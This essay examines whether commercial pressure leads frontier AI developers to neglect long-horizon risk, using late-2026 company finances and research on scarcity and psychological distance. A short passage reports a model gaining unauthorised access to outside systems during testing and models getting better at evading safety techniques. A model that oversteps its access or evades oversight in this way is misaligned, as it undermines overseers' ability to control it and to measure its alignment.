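# How immediate commercial pressure narrows AI developers' attention to long-horizon risks

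## The claim and what would have to be true

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google competes with both as part of a much larger business. Leaders of these companies have warned that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, but the companies also sell it, in a market where rivals release new models within days of one another. Critics argue that commercial pressure leads developers to neglect long-horizon risk. Commercial pressure here means demands for revenue, funding, market position or release speed that a company must meet soon. Long-horizon risk means possible harm that would come well after the decisions that make it more or less likely.

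Psychology and behavioural economics offer three ideas about how that could happen. People who feel short of something they need, such as money or time, may focus on it so much that they neglect other matters (scarcity). People may think about distant events more abstractly than near ones (construal level). They may also give extra weight to immediate gains and losses (present bias). Researchers developed all three ideas mainly by studying individuals, few of whom ran companies.

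The common claim about AI companies is mostly about money. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over five years. She wrote that developers must outpace their competitors to profit from that spending, and that critics expect this incentive to outweigh any push for safety. This account doesn't require developers to reason badly, since they may see the danger clearly and go ahead because it is profitable. The psychological version makes the stronger claim that the people in charge would, by their own values, decide differently if commercial pressure did not shape how they think.

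### Commercial pressure in late 2026

November 2026 illustrates the pace of competition. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, priced 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) described this as part of a continuing price war. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the day Anthropic priced its initial public offering. OpenAI openly compared the new Astra with Fable 5.2, and Lellouche (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra et Sol*, wondered whether OpenAI had timed the launch to unsettle Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the models as better at professional work and lower in cost.

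Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, and the market briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares had sold at $83 and closed the first day at just over $97, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Valuations this large create pressure because, as Mills pointed out, a company must keep offering better models to justify them.

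OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and that the company felt no pressure to list. Days earlier, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accusing AI's makers of moving fast and irresponsibly. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety concern seriously but noted that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and are still waiting for a way to cash out. By November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that OpenAI expects to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

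The two companies' finances differ a good deal. The table draws on figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which come from press reports and Anthropic's filings. The adjusted operating margin is the profit or loss from running the business, excluding certain costs, as a share of revenue.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
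| Growth on the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Stock market | expects to be ready in 2027 | listed 19 November 2026 |

The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The margins are more informative. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so it depends on investors continuing to fund it. Anthropic is close to breaking even, although its growth has slowed sharply from 144% in the second quarter.

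Anthropic's pressure comes from what it has promised to buy. Its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, lists seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the company must pay 70% of that, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Tully also found that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. The proceeds of the share sale would raise that to about $203 billion, less than half of what it must pay. The payments will not all be due at once, but sales will have to keep growing to cover them.

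Shareholders have little formal power to hurry Anthropic, because its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a single special share (Anthropic (2026), in *Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Customers and partners may have more influence. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half of revenue passes through cloud marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for users (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

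### Noticing a risk, weighing it, acting on it

People who complain that AI companies "ignore" long-horizon risk conflate three things: whether developers notice a risk (attention), how much it counts when they decide (weight), and what they then do (action).

Anthropic's conduct this autumn shows how far a developer's commercial decisions can diverge from its stated concern about long-term risks. On 26 October the company told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some of its own people share this worry. Nolan notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Fourteen days after the disclosure, Anthropic released its newest models and undercut its rival's price.

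A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company's managers focus on, since companies have legal reasons to disclose every danger they can think of. But people who know the companies from inside describe the same thing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since been invited to speak to staff there, told Mills that the companies have "conflicted feelings and internal discussion" about whether they should stop, though a company can discuss a risk constantly and still release its models.

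The release does not show how much weight Anthropic's managers gave the danger. They may have taken it very seriously and judged that other considerations outweighed it, or they may have discussed it at length but given it little weight when they set the date. Mowshowitz leaned towards the view that the prospectus played down the danger and treated most problems of alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) as routine engineering. But that is one reader's judgement of a document written to sell shares, and the managers' deliberations may have gone differently.

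### The argument in five premises

For psychology to explain the neglect of long-horizon risk, all of the following must be true.

1. The company is under commercial pressure.
2. The pressure puts its decision-makers in one of three states: they feel short of something they need, the risk seems remote to them, or they face a choice between a cost today and a benefit later.
3. That state lowers the attention or the weight they give to long-horizon risk.
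4. The effect survives the company's procedures, including its written rules, its specialist safety staff and its board.
5. The effect explains the company's conduct better than its incentives or its beliefs do.

The argument requires every premise to be true, so someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole argument about 33% likely.

The November figures are good support for the existence of pressure but much weaker evidence about managers' states of mind. Managers with $122 billion in hand might still feel short of money with $441 billion of unavoidable bills ahead, because scarcity depends on what people feel they need. They are more likely to feel short of time and computing capacity. The link from pressure to remoteness is even weaker, since a risk can seem remote to somebody under no pressure at all. Developers have to weigh a sacrifice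 today against a benefit later whenever a precaution requires a large sacrifice now, and pressure makes that choice harder by increasing the sacrifice. For example, three months of extra testing puts a developer at a greater disadvantage when a rival is about to release.

Experiments can test whether these states lower people's attention to long-term risks or the weight they give them, but most experiments test people one at a time. Companies decide through committees and rules, some of which exist to counter short-term thinking. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The trustees do not feel the pressure of a launch week as a product manager does. However, Mowshowitz judged the trust a good governance body without much focus on AI safety, and pointed out that founders and employees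 together can overrule it. Procedures can also spread a bias, because once senior managers have fixed a release date, everybody below them works to it, including people who would have chosen another.

The argument is most vulnerable to the objection that incentives or beliefs could explain the same behavior. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development by itself, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research. A clear-headed company could reason that way if it faced a race incentive (a reason to cut precautions because a rival that cuts them would get ahead). Sincere optimism could also lead a company to continue. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that people are capable of working out how to scale these models safely, and a manager who believes that has no reason to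 stop.

Psychological bias and commercial incentives usually push a company in the same direction, so a hurried release is poor evidence for one explanation over the other. Cases where they would lead to different decisions are better evidence. If a company skips an inexpensive precaution that would not have made it fall behind a rival, incentives explain little and psychology may explain a lot. If it skips only the precautions that would have driven customers away, there is little left for psychology to explain.

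There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers put an AI company's staff under commercial pressure and measured how they then treated long-horizon risk. A company could run one by randomly assigning some teams a fixed release date and others an open one, then comparing the hazards they wrote down (attention), how heavily those hazards counted in their recommendations (weight) and the safeguards they adopted (action). For now, the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on other people, studies of ordinary firms, accident inquiries and the public record of what AI companies have done.

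### Underweight compared with what?

Judging that a company gives a risk too little weight requires a standard for comparison. At least three are possible: the company's own estimate of the risk, its own earlier plans, and the full harm to society. The same decision can give the risk enough weight by one standard and too little by another.

A hypothetical company worth $2 trillion is considering a delay for extra testing. The delay would cost $5 billion, and the company's staff estimate that the testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. If the catastrophe would wipe out the company, the testing is worth 0.001 × $2 trillion, or $2 billion, to its owners. If the company counts only their losses, releasing immediately is consistent with its own estimate. But if the same catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, the testing is worth $100 billion to society, twenty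 times what it costs. By that standard the company has failed badly, even though it made no error of reasoning. The gap is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides.

If the company had promised this testing a year earlier, and had learned nothing since that changed the calculation, it would also fail by the standard of its earlier plans. Suppose instead that the old plan required no testing, but the staff now believe testing would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The testing would be worth $20 billion to the owners alone, so a company that stuck to its plan and released without testing would be ignoring its own estimate.

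Real companies are harder to judge. Amodei's 10% to 25% is his personal estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, across all developers, whereas a release decision depends on how much risk one more model adds. Someone who accepts 25% and also believes that rivals would carry on regardless can release a model without contradicting himself. A change of plan may reflect new information rather than inconsistency over time. The full harm to society is the most uncertain of all. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry (Nolan). Insurers ordinarily turn part of a future harm into a premium that the company pays now, but they may be unable to do so for harm on this scale.

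The law partly determines whose losses a company should count. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. So it cannot defend a release merely by showing that the release made money for stockholders. But this duty does not specify how much weight each consideration should get.

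The most important test of the psychological claim is whether a company's decisions are consistent with its own estimates and earlier plans. A self-interested firm that was thinking clearly would routinely fail a test based on social cost, so failing that test is not evidence of scarcity, remoteness or present bias.

### When a distant risk comes near

The claim assumes that the risk is far off, which is less certain than it was. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing (Nolan). The company also told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It added that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline (Nolan). None of this is a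 catastrophe, but AI that improves AI was once a topic for speculation about the far future, and Mowshowitz took it to be Anthropic's core business plan.

The three psychological ideas imply different things about a risk that draws closer. If remoteness caused the neglect, the neglect should fade as the danger becomes recent, specific and local. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is one case to examine for this effect. Under the standard form of present bias, the neglect would last longer, because people favour today over every later date. A harm six months away gets the same extra discount as one twenty years away, and only a harm that is practically immediate escapes it. Under scarcity, people neglect whatever lies outside the pressing need, near or far, so a safety problem gets their full attention only once it becomes the pressing need, for instance when a security breach threatens sales.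 A race incentive need not weaken as the risk draws closer, and may grow stronger as developers get closer to the prize.

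## Scarcity: how having too little focuses attention

The best-known account of how scarcity changes people's thinking is *Scarcity* (2013), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need". One of their examples is Shawn, an office manager in Cleveland who bounced a cheque because he had forgotten a $22 purchase. Another is Mullainathan himself, who was behind on everything, resolved to refuse all new work, and a week later wanted to write a chapter for somebody else's book. Mullainathan and Shafir thought both men were making the same mistake, one with money and the other with time. If they are right, even a company with billions in the bank could make it.

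### From shortage to debt

The theory starts with how scarcity affects attention. People with plenty of money buy groceries without much thought. For people who are short of money, each trip to the shop is a problem that holds their attention. This focus has benefits. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2012), in *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, pointed out that low-income shoppers are more likely than others to notice when a larger packet costs more per unit.

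When people focus on a pressing shortage, they have less attention for everything else. A family working out how to pay for this week's food may not think about next month's rent, or may put off a small repair until it becomes a large one. Researchers call this narrowing of attention "tunnelling".

Tunnelling leads to debt. A payday loan meets today's need, and the borrower is not thinking about its future cost, which would explain why people accept interest rates that can approach 800%. Busy people similarly borrow time when they ask for an extension. In both cases the borrower has less money or time later, so the shortage gets worse and takes up even more of their attention.

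Tunnelling differs from present bias, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who is tunnelling hasn't thought about next month's bill, whereas someone with present bias has thought about it but gives it too little weight. A reminder should therefore help with tunnelling but do little for present bias.

### Five experiments with artificial shortages

Poor and rich people differ in many ways besides how much they have, so it is hard to isolate the effects of scarcity by comparing them. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir therefore randomly assigned people to be "poor" or "rich" in games. Poor players got a small budget of guesses, shots or seconds and rich players got a large one, divided equally among the rounds. Players could save what they did not use, and in most of the games some could also borrow from later rounds.

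In the quiz game, 143 people from the Princeton University community tried to guess the five most popular answers to survey questions, as on the television show *Family Feud*, for a chance to win $50 gift certificates. Poor players had 300 seconds in all, or 15 per round, and rich players had 1,000, or 50 per round. Some players could not borrow, some could borrow seconds without interest, and the rest gave up two seconds of their budget for each extra second they took.

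Suppose a poor player whose loans carry interest borrows five seconds in every round. Each round then uses 15 + (2 × 5) = 25 seconds of the budget and provides 20 seconds of play. The budget lasts 12 rounds instead of 20, and the player gets 240 seconds of play instead of 300. The player gets a little longer on twelve questions but never sees the other eight, and so misses any easy answers they had.

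Poor players borrowed 22% of their budget on average, and rich players 8%. The poor scored best when they could not borrow, less well when they could borrow without interest, and worst when loans carried interest. The rich scored about the same in all three conditions. Borrowing was optional, so having the option should not have hurt a player who used it well. The researchers therefore concluded that the poor had borrowed too much, not just more than the rich.

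In another version, players could see the effect of their debt during the game. After each round, the time left was divided equally among the remaining rounds, so a player who borrowed five seconds at the start had 275 seconds for the remaining 19 rounds, or about 14.5 seconds each. Poor players saw their time per round shrink but kept borrowing. They borrowed 27% of their budget, while rich players borrowed 3% of theirs, and poor players' borrowing rose relative to the time they had left.

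The remaining experiments were designed to show why. In a shooting game similar to *Angry Birds*, 68 people had either 30 shots (the "poor") or 150 (the "rich"). The poor typically took about 3.2 seconds to aim the first shot of a level, and the rich about 2.3. Among players who could not borrow, the poor also scored more points per shot, 2.31 against 1.67. The longer poor players spent aiming, the more shots they borrowed from later rounds, with a correlation of 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This was the main statistical evidence that focusing on the current round made people neglect later ones.

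A second quiz experiment tested neglect more directly. Some of its 137 players could see the next round's question at the bottom of the screen, which helped them judge whether to stay on the current question or move on. These previews improved rich players' performance but made no difference to poor players, who seemed too absorbed to look ahead. Finally, 60 people played a word-puzzle game and then took a test of attention. Those allowed fewer guesses did worse on the test, and the researchers inferred that concentrating so hard had tired them.

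A simpler explanation could account for much of the borrowing. Perhaps everybody plays each round until they are satisfied with it. Fifty seconds is usually enough for that and fifteen is not, so the same habit would put only the poor players into debt, without scarcity changing how anyone thought. The researchers considered this, but their reply depended entirely on two results, which were that the poor players had been more engaged in the word-puzzle game and in the shooting game.

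### What held up in replication

Another team failed to replicate the word-puzzle experiment. Partly in response, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five of their own experiments in *An exercise in self-replication* (2019). They registered their plans in advance and recruited far larger samples through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After exclusions, each experiment had 876 to 1,439 people. Of the 13 original analyses, nine held up, two gave much weaker results in the same direction, and two failed.

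| What the researchers tested | 2012 result | 2019 result |
|---|---|---|
| Points per shot, poor and rich | 2.31 and 1.67 | 2.42 and 1.91 |
| Share of budget borrowed in the shooting game, poor and rich | 0.24 and 0.02 | 0.20 and 0.03 |
| Share of budget borrowed in the quiz game, poor and rich | 0.22 and 0.08 | 0.29 and 0.08 |
| Correlation between time spent aiming and later borrowing | 0.34 | −0.007 |
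| Whether previews help the rich more than the poor | yes (p = 0.04) | not significant (p = 0.27) |
| Correct answers on the later attention test, poor and rich | 45.1 and 52.9 | 44.1 and 42.0 |

The borrowing results are strong. Players who were short of shots or seconds borrowed several times as much as the others and did clearly worse when they could borrow. The finding that they used each shot or second more carefully is also fairly well established, although the gap in aiming time on the first shot of the game nearly vanished.

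The link between focus and neglect did not hold up, as players who concentrated harder on the current round no longer borrowed more. Previews improved the rich players' scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, down from 0.67 in the original experiment, and still did not help the poor players. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time (p = 0.27), so the result does not rule neglect out. But because the previews barely helped anyone, it was also hard to show that poor players were neglecting useful information.

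The argument that commercial pressure makes AI developers overlook catastrophe requires the pressing task to push the distant one out of mind. Evidence that people under pressure work hard and borrow from the future is not enough. The previews were the closest equivalent in these experiments to an easy precaution, since players could see what was coming without giving anything up, but that test gave one of the weakest results. Shah and colleagues described the evidence for neglect as weaker and asked what else might cause the over-borrowing. One possible explanation is still that players kept playing until they were satisfied.

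Eye-tracking provides better evidence. Tomm and Zhao (2016), in *Scarcity captures attention and induces neglect*, asked 190 students at the University of British Columbia to order a meal from a menu with an imaginary budget of either $20 or $100. A line at the bottom offered an 18% student discount. Students with $20 spent 21% of their viewing time on the prices, compared with 15% for students with $100. They spent 0.8% of their viewing time on the discount, compared with 1.8% for students with $100, although they needed the discount more.

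Other results from the same experiment weaken the case for tunnelling. Similar proportions of the poor and rich groups looked at the discount at some point (47% and 55%) and later said they had noticed it (38% and 35%). Fewer than five of the 190 participants asked for it. In two further experiments, Tomm and Zhao found that students with a small budget of money or calories remembered the scarce quantity more accurately and the other no less accurately. So a tight budget changed how long people looked at things but did not clearly change what they knew. The discount was also available immediately, which makes it a poor stand-in for a risk years away. *Financial scarcity and financial avoidance* (Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of financial scarcity on its eye-tracking measure.

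### When people imagine being poor

In much of the later research, researchers replaced games with a quicker method, asking people to recall or imagine being short of something and then measuring a judgement or choice. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, selected 20 studies from papers that cited the 2012 experiments and repeated each online with two and a half times as many participants as the original. Only four produced a statistically significant effect, and in 30% the effect went in the opposite direction to the original.

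In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review and an assessment* (2022), O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues withdrew one replication from the tally because its materials differed from the original's, and acknowledged that two of the 20 effects had not been significant originally. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao had also found errors in the analysis of their own studies, and published a letter of objection, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). Correcting those errors hardly changed the numbers (one correlation rose from 0.027 to 0.033). The audit covered only studies that could run online, so it provides little evidence about people who are actually poor.

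In three of the four successes, people imagined a financial constraint and then made a financial or consumer decision. One of the four matters a good deal here because it measured how far ahead people look. In *Stuck in Time*, Bickel, Wilson and colleagues (2016) recruited 599 people online and had some of them imagine that they had just lost their job, had to spend all their savings on moving in with a relative, and could not claim unemployment benefit. Others imagined a transfer to another department with a 2% raise. Everyone then chose repeatedly between $500 now and $1,000 later, while the researchers varied the delay until the two options seemed equally good.

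That point gives a discount rate, *k*, which is 1 divided by the delay at which the later sum loses half its value. The job-loss story multiplied *k* by about 3.6 (an increase of 1.29 in its natural logarithm). If someone in the comparison group would wait a year for the larger sum, someone who had imagined losing a job would wait about 100 days. The story also multiplied the discount rate for future losses by about 2.9. The result for losses is closer to the case of AI risk, because it means people who felt poor were less bothered by future harm.

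*Adapting temporal preference to scarcity* describes a survey of Americans in late March and early June 2020, during the pandemic. People who reported larger income shocks discounted the future more steeply, and those whose situation worsened between the two dates became more impatient. Because this was a survey, something else about these people could explain part of the link.

None of this shows that people stopped thinking about the future, since someone who has just lost a job has a very good reason to take $500 today. *Scarcity and Intertemporal Choice* (Sharma, Tully and Wang, 2022) tested that explanation using survey data and five preregistered studies with 7,728 people in total. People preferred smaller, earlier rewards when a shortage threatened something they needed soon, but this preference weakened and sometimes reversed when the shortage threatened something further off, such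 as the cost of a future wedding. They were choosing whatever would best meet the threatened need. Losing income may also change how long a delay feels, a possibility that *Perceived temporal distortions may explain the effect of precarity on intertemporal choices* explores.

In *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) provides further evidence that people short of money can still consider the future. She offered 1,229 people a way to bind themselves to a patient choice. Those who decided eight days before payday, when money was tightest, were 34% more likely to accept than those who decided the day after payday. If they had been tunnelling completely, they would have had no reason to protect their future selves, but they seem to have known that they were likely to give in.

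### Does shortage make people think less well?

Mullainathan and Shafir also claimed that scarcity takes up mental capacity, or "bandwidth", leaving less for any other task. This is separate from tunnelling, which concerns where attention goes. In a New Jersey shopping mall, they and Zhao asked people to think about paying for a car repair and then gave them a test of abstract reasoning. Richer and poorer shoppers did equally well when the repair cost $300, but when it cost $3,000, the poorer shoppers did worse by the equivalent of 13 or 14 IQ points. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) also reports that Indian sugarcane farmers scored lower on cognitive tests before the harvest, when they had little money, than after it.

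Later studies suggest a much smaller effect, if there is one. In *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025) combined 14 studies of real changes in people's finances, with about 30,000 participants. Having more money improved performance by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, or about one point on an IQ scale. They called the evidence inconclusive because the data were only 1.35 times as likely if the effect existed as if it did not. Studies that gave people cash with no conditions offered some support for an effect, but only in three of 12 analyses. Studies comparing people before and after payday offered some evidence against one.

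*Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (De Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024) found a larger deficit of 0.43 standard deviations among people in financial scarcity. But it included many studies that only compared poorer people with richer ones, and the deficit shrank to 0.15 when the analysis accounted for education. The smaller set of studies by Szecsi and colleagues is the better guide to how a temporary shortage affects a person's thinking. Neither analysis measured whether people neglected the future, which someone could do and still score well on a reasoning test.

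The strongest field evidence for the theory comes from rural Odisha, in India. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024) employed 408 low-income men for two weeks to make disposable plates from leaves, at a fixed rate per plate. It was the lean season, and 86% of the men were worried about their finances. Some received their earnings to date four days before the end, while the others had to wait until the last day. Both groups earned the same rate, so only the timing of their pay differed.

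Many of the men paid early used the money to repay loans and buy household goods, mostly on the same day. From the next day, the group paid early produced 6.9% more than the others. They also seemed to make fewer careless mistakes, which the researchers measured by checking the plates for stray holes and wasted leaves. That reduction was statistically uncertain across the whole group (p = 0.09) but clearer among the poorer workers (p = 0.04), whose output also rose most. When the researchers raised the payment per plate instead, the men produced more but were no more careful, so the better attention came from financial relief and not simply from greater effort.

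The experiment is impressive because it involved real money, real work and a real shortage. But it shows people distracted from their job by a shortage of money outside it, whereas at an AI company under commercial pressure, the job itself is the pressing need. Applied directly, the Odisha result implies that anxious developers would make more mistakes in everything they do, including the product, rather than build an excellent product and overlook long-horizon risk. Kaur and colleagues also took no position on whether worry, anxiety or something else had distracted the workers.

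### Rich companies that are short of something

Wealthy people can also experience scarcity. Shah told the Bangor Daily News that it was striking that people from the Princeton community, once short of a resource, behaved just like people who had been out of work for some time (*Study when resources are scarce most people forfeit the future*, 2012). Sharma and colleagues cited earlier findings that over a quarter of American families earning more than $100,000 feel they have too little money. Anthropic could be in a similar position because its unavoidable payments far exceed its cash.

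The experiments fit some of an AI company's shortages better than others. Time is the closest match, because the quiz game made people short of time and its borrowing results held up. A team that must answer a rival's release within days is in a similar situation. Computing power also works like a budget, since a chip running a safety test cannot serve a paying customer at the same time. If staff tunnelled on computing power, they would become very good at getting the most from their chips and would give little thought to work that didn't ease the shortage.

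A company can lose its lead just because a rival moves faster, whereas players in these games spent their own shots and seconds, which no opponent could take away. A race incentive therefore explains a company's hurry to protect its lead at least as easily as tunnelling does.

Scarcity may also have weaker effects on a company than on a person. In *The Impact of Agency on Time and Risk Preferences*, Gneezy, Imas and Jaroszewicz (2018) used data from more than 86,000 people worldwide and two experiments of their own. They found that scarcity made people less patient, but that giving people control over the scarcity removed the effect. AI companies have a lot of control over some of their shortages, since they can raise money, sign contracts for more chips and choose their own release dates. They have little control over when a competitor launches. If this result carries over to firms, pressure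 from rivals is more likely to shorten their outlook than a lack of cash.

Companies can also divide attention among people. In the quiz game, the player racing to answer the current question was the only one who could read the preview. An AI company can employ a safety team whose whole job is to study long-horizon risks. If that team does this well, the product team's tunnelling does little harm unless the safety team is working to the same deadline or nobody with authority listens to it. The safety team may have to persuade a chief executive who is tired and days from a launch.

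Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that a company that fears running out of computing power in five years has reason to plan patiently for it, and Anthropic's huge computing contracts suggest long-term planning. But a company can plan far ahead for chips without looking as far ahead for danger. If tunnelling does occur in AI companies, managers' inattention would depend more on the subject than on the date. They might have a detailed forecast of their computing needs in 2031 but only a vague idea of what could go wrong with the models by then.

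### What borrowing would mean for an AI company

Postponing safety work is the obvious equivalent of borrowing. A company releases a model on the planned date and leaves some testing, or a repair to a known weakness, until afterwards. The equivalent of interest is the extra effort needed if the work has become harder by then, perhaps because customers depend on the model or engineers have built other systems on top of it.

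A hypothetical company releases a model every 12 weeks and plans to spend nine weeks on the product and three on safety. Under pressure, it postpones two weeks of safety work, which will take four weeks if done later. In the next cycle it owes seven weeks of safety work, its usual three plus those four, which leaves five weeks for the product instead of nine. The temptation to postpone is now much greater. Poor players in the version of the quiz with visible debt fell into a similar cycle and kept borrowing even though they could see their instalments shrink.

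Postponing work can still be sensible. If a test takes no longer after the release than before it, and little can go wrong in between, the company loses little by waiting. We can say the players borrowed too much because they scored lower than similar players who could not borrow. By the same standard, a company postpones too much if it meets its own aims less well than it would have if it had been unable to postpone the work.

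The comparison fails when the company never does the work. Quiz players faced the consequences of their own borrowing within minutes. A developer that skips research on a catastrophe twenty years away may never face any, and if the catastrophe happens, most of the harm will fall on other people. Skipping the research therefore creates an externality rather than a loan, and a long list of unfinished safety work is not in itself evidence of tunnelling.

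A company's own records could help separate the two. If staff put off inexpensive tasks in the weeks before a release, and those tasks would have saved the company trouble in the next quarter, tunnelling would be a reasonable explanation, especially if nobody had mentioned the tasks and staff returned to them as soon as the deadline passed. Tunnelling is not the explanation if the minutes show that managers discussed a task at length before postponing it.

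## Psychological distance: whether far-off events are thought about differently

Managers can discuss a danger at length and still picture it only vaguely, because it seems far away. Construal level theory is the best-known account of how distance might have this effect. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed it in the 1990s, using "construal" to mean how a person mentally represents something. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), they proposed that people represent distant events by a few general features that seem essential, and near events by their concrete details. Someone may think of an act planned for next year as "helping another person", but think of the same act tonight as giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway.

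The theory covers four kinds of distance. An event can be far away in time or space, involve people unlike oneself, or be unlikely to happen. Trope and Liberman expected all four to make thinking more abstract. A catastrophe that AI might cause in 2045 is years away, uncertain, and likely to harm mostly strangers, so in theory developers would think about it very abstractly.

Abstract thinking about an action is mostly about why to do it, and concrete thinking is mostly about how. Trope and Liberman linked abstract thinking to desirability, which is the value of the result (such as a job offer), and concrete thinking to feasibility, which is how easy the result is to get (such as the hours it takes to apply). They claimed that desirability counts for more in a decision when the action is far off, and feasibility when it is close.

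They suspected that people think about the distant future in generalities out of habit, even when they know as much about next year as about tomorrow. The habit is sensible in most cases, because details about the distant future are usually unreliable or unavailable, and there is normally time to settle them later.

### Tomorrow or next year

The founding experiment was Study 1 of *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions* (Liberman and Trope, 1998). Thirty-two people imagined doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year. They first described several activities in their own words. A description of reading science fiction, for example, counted as abstract if it gave the purpose (broadening one's horizons) and concrete if it gave the means (flipping pages). Participants then chose between two descriptions of each of 19 activities, such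 as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for locking a door.

People who imagined next year gave more abstract descriptions, and chose more abstract descriptions in the choice task, than people who imagined tomorrow. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) later repeated the choice task in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. They calculated that the original groups had differed by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92), a very large effect for psychology. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the next-year group would outscore a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time. The original study had few participants, so the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.18 to 1.66.

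Later experiments examined decisions. In one, students in Tel Aviv had to complete two assignments for a psychology course, one immediately and one nine weeks later. Some topics were interesting (romantic love) and others dull (the history of social psychology), and the readings were either in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Students favored ease over interest for the immediate assignment but interest over ease for the later one, even though they had a week to do each.

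In another experiment, people planned how many hours to spend on activities such as studying, paid work and watching television. Their plans totaled 67.5 hours for the coming week and 81.5 hours for a week one year later. Those who planned more academic work for the coming week tended to plan less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42), but this trade-off almost disappeared for the distant week (0.09). Trope and Liberman concluded that people planning far ahead consider each activity separately and forget that it takes time from the others.

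Distance in time also seemed to affect how people gamble. A 10% chance of $40 and a 90% chance of $4.44 are both worth about $4 on average. People bid most for bets with a high chance of a small prize when they were going to play the same day, but for bets with a low chance of a large prize when they were going to play two months later.

### What the theory predicts about a catastrophe

The theory does not clearly predict that people will ignore a catastrophe because it is far away. According to the theory, people give more weight to essentials and less to details when an event is distant, and the essential fact about a catastrophe is that it would be terrible. In one supporting experiment, people expected a bad day a year from now to be worse than a bad day tomorrow. If the gambling results hold for losses as well as prizes, they also suggest that people would care more about the size of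 a distant disaster and less about its low probability.

The theory makes a clearer prediction about precautions. According to Trope and Liberman, the further away an option is, the closer its appeal moves to the value of its abstract features. They gave no formula, but a weighted average captures the idea:

V = w × A + (1 − w) × C

Here V is the overall appeal of the option, A is the value of its purpose, and C is the value of its practical details. The weight on the purpose, w, increases with distance.

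Suppose an AI company pledges to pause development if one of its models reaches a specified level of danger, which its managers expect to take at least four years. Preventing a catastrophe is worth +10 to them. The practical side of a pause is worth −10, because customers would leave, chips would sit idle and rivals would hire away staff. If the weight w that managers give to preventing a catastrophe is 0.8 at this distance, and the practical side gets the remaining 0.2, the pledge is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and they make it gladly. Four years later, a model reaches the danger level. If w has fallen to 0.3, pausing is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, and the managers look for a way to avoid it, even though the danger and the practical losses are the same as before.

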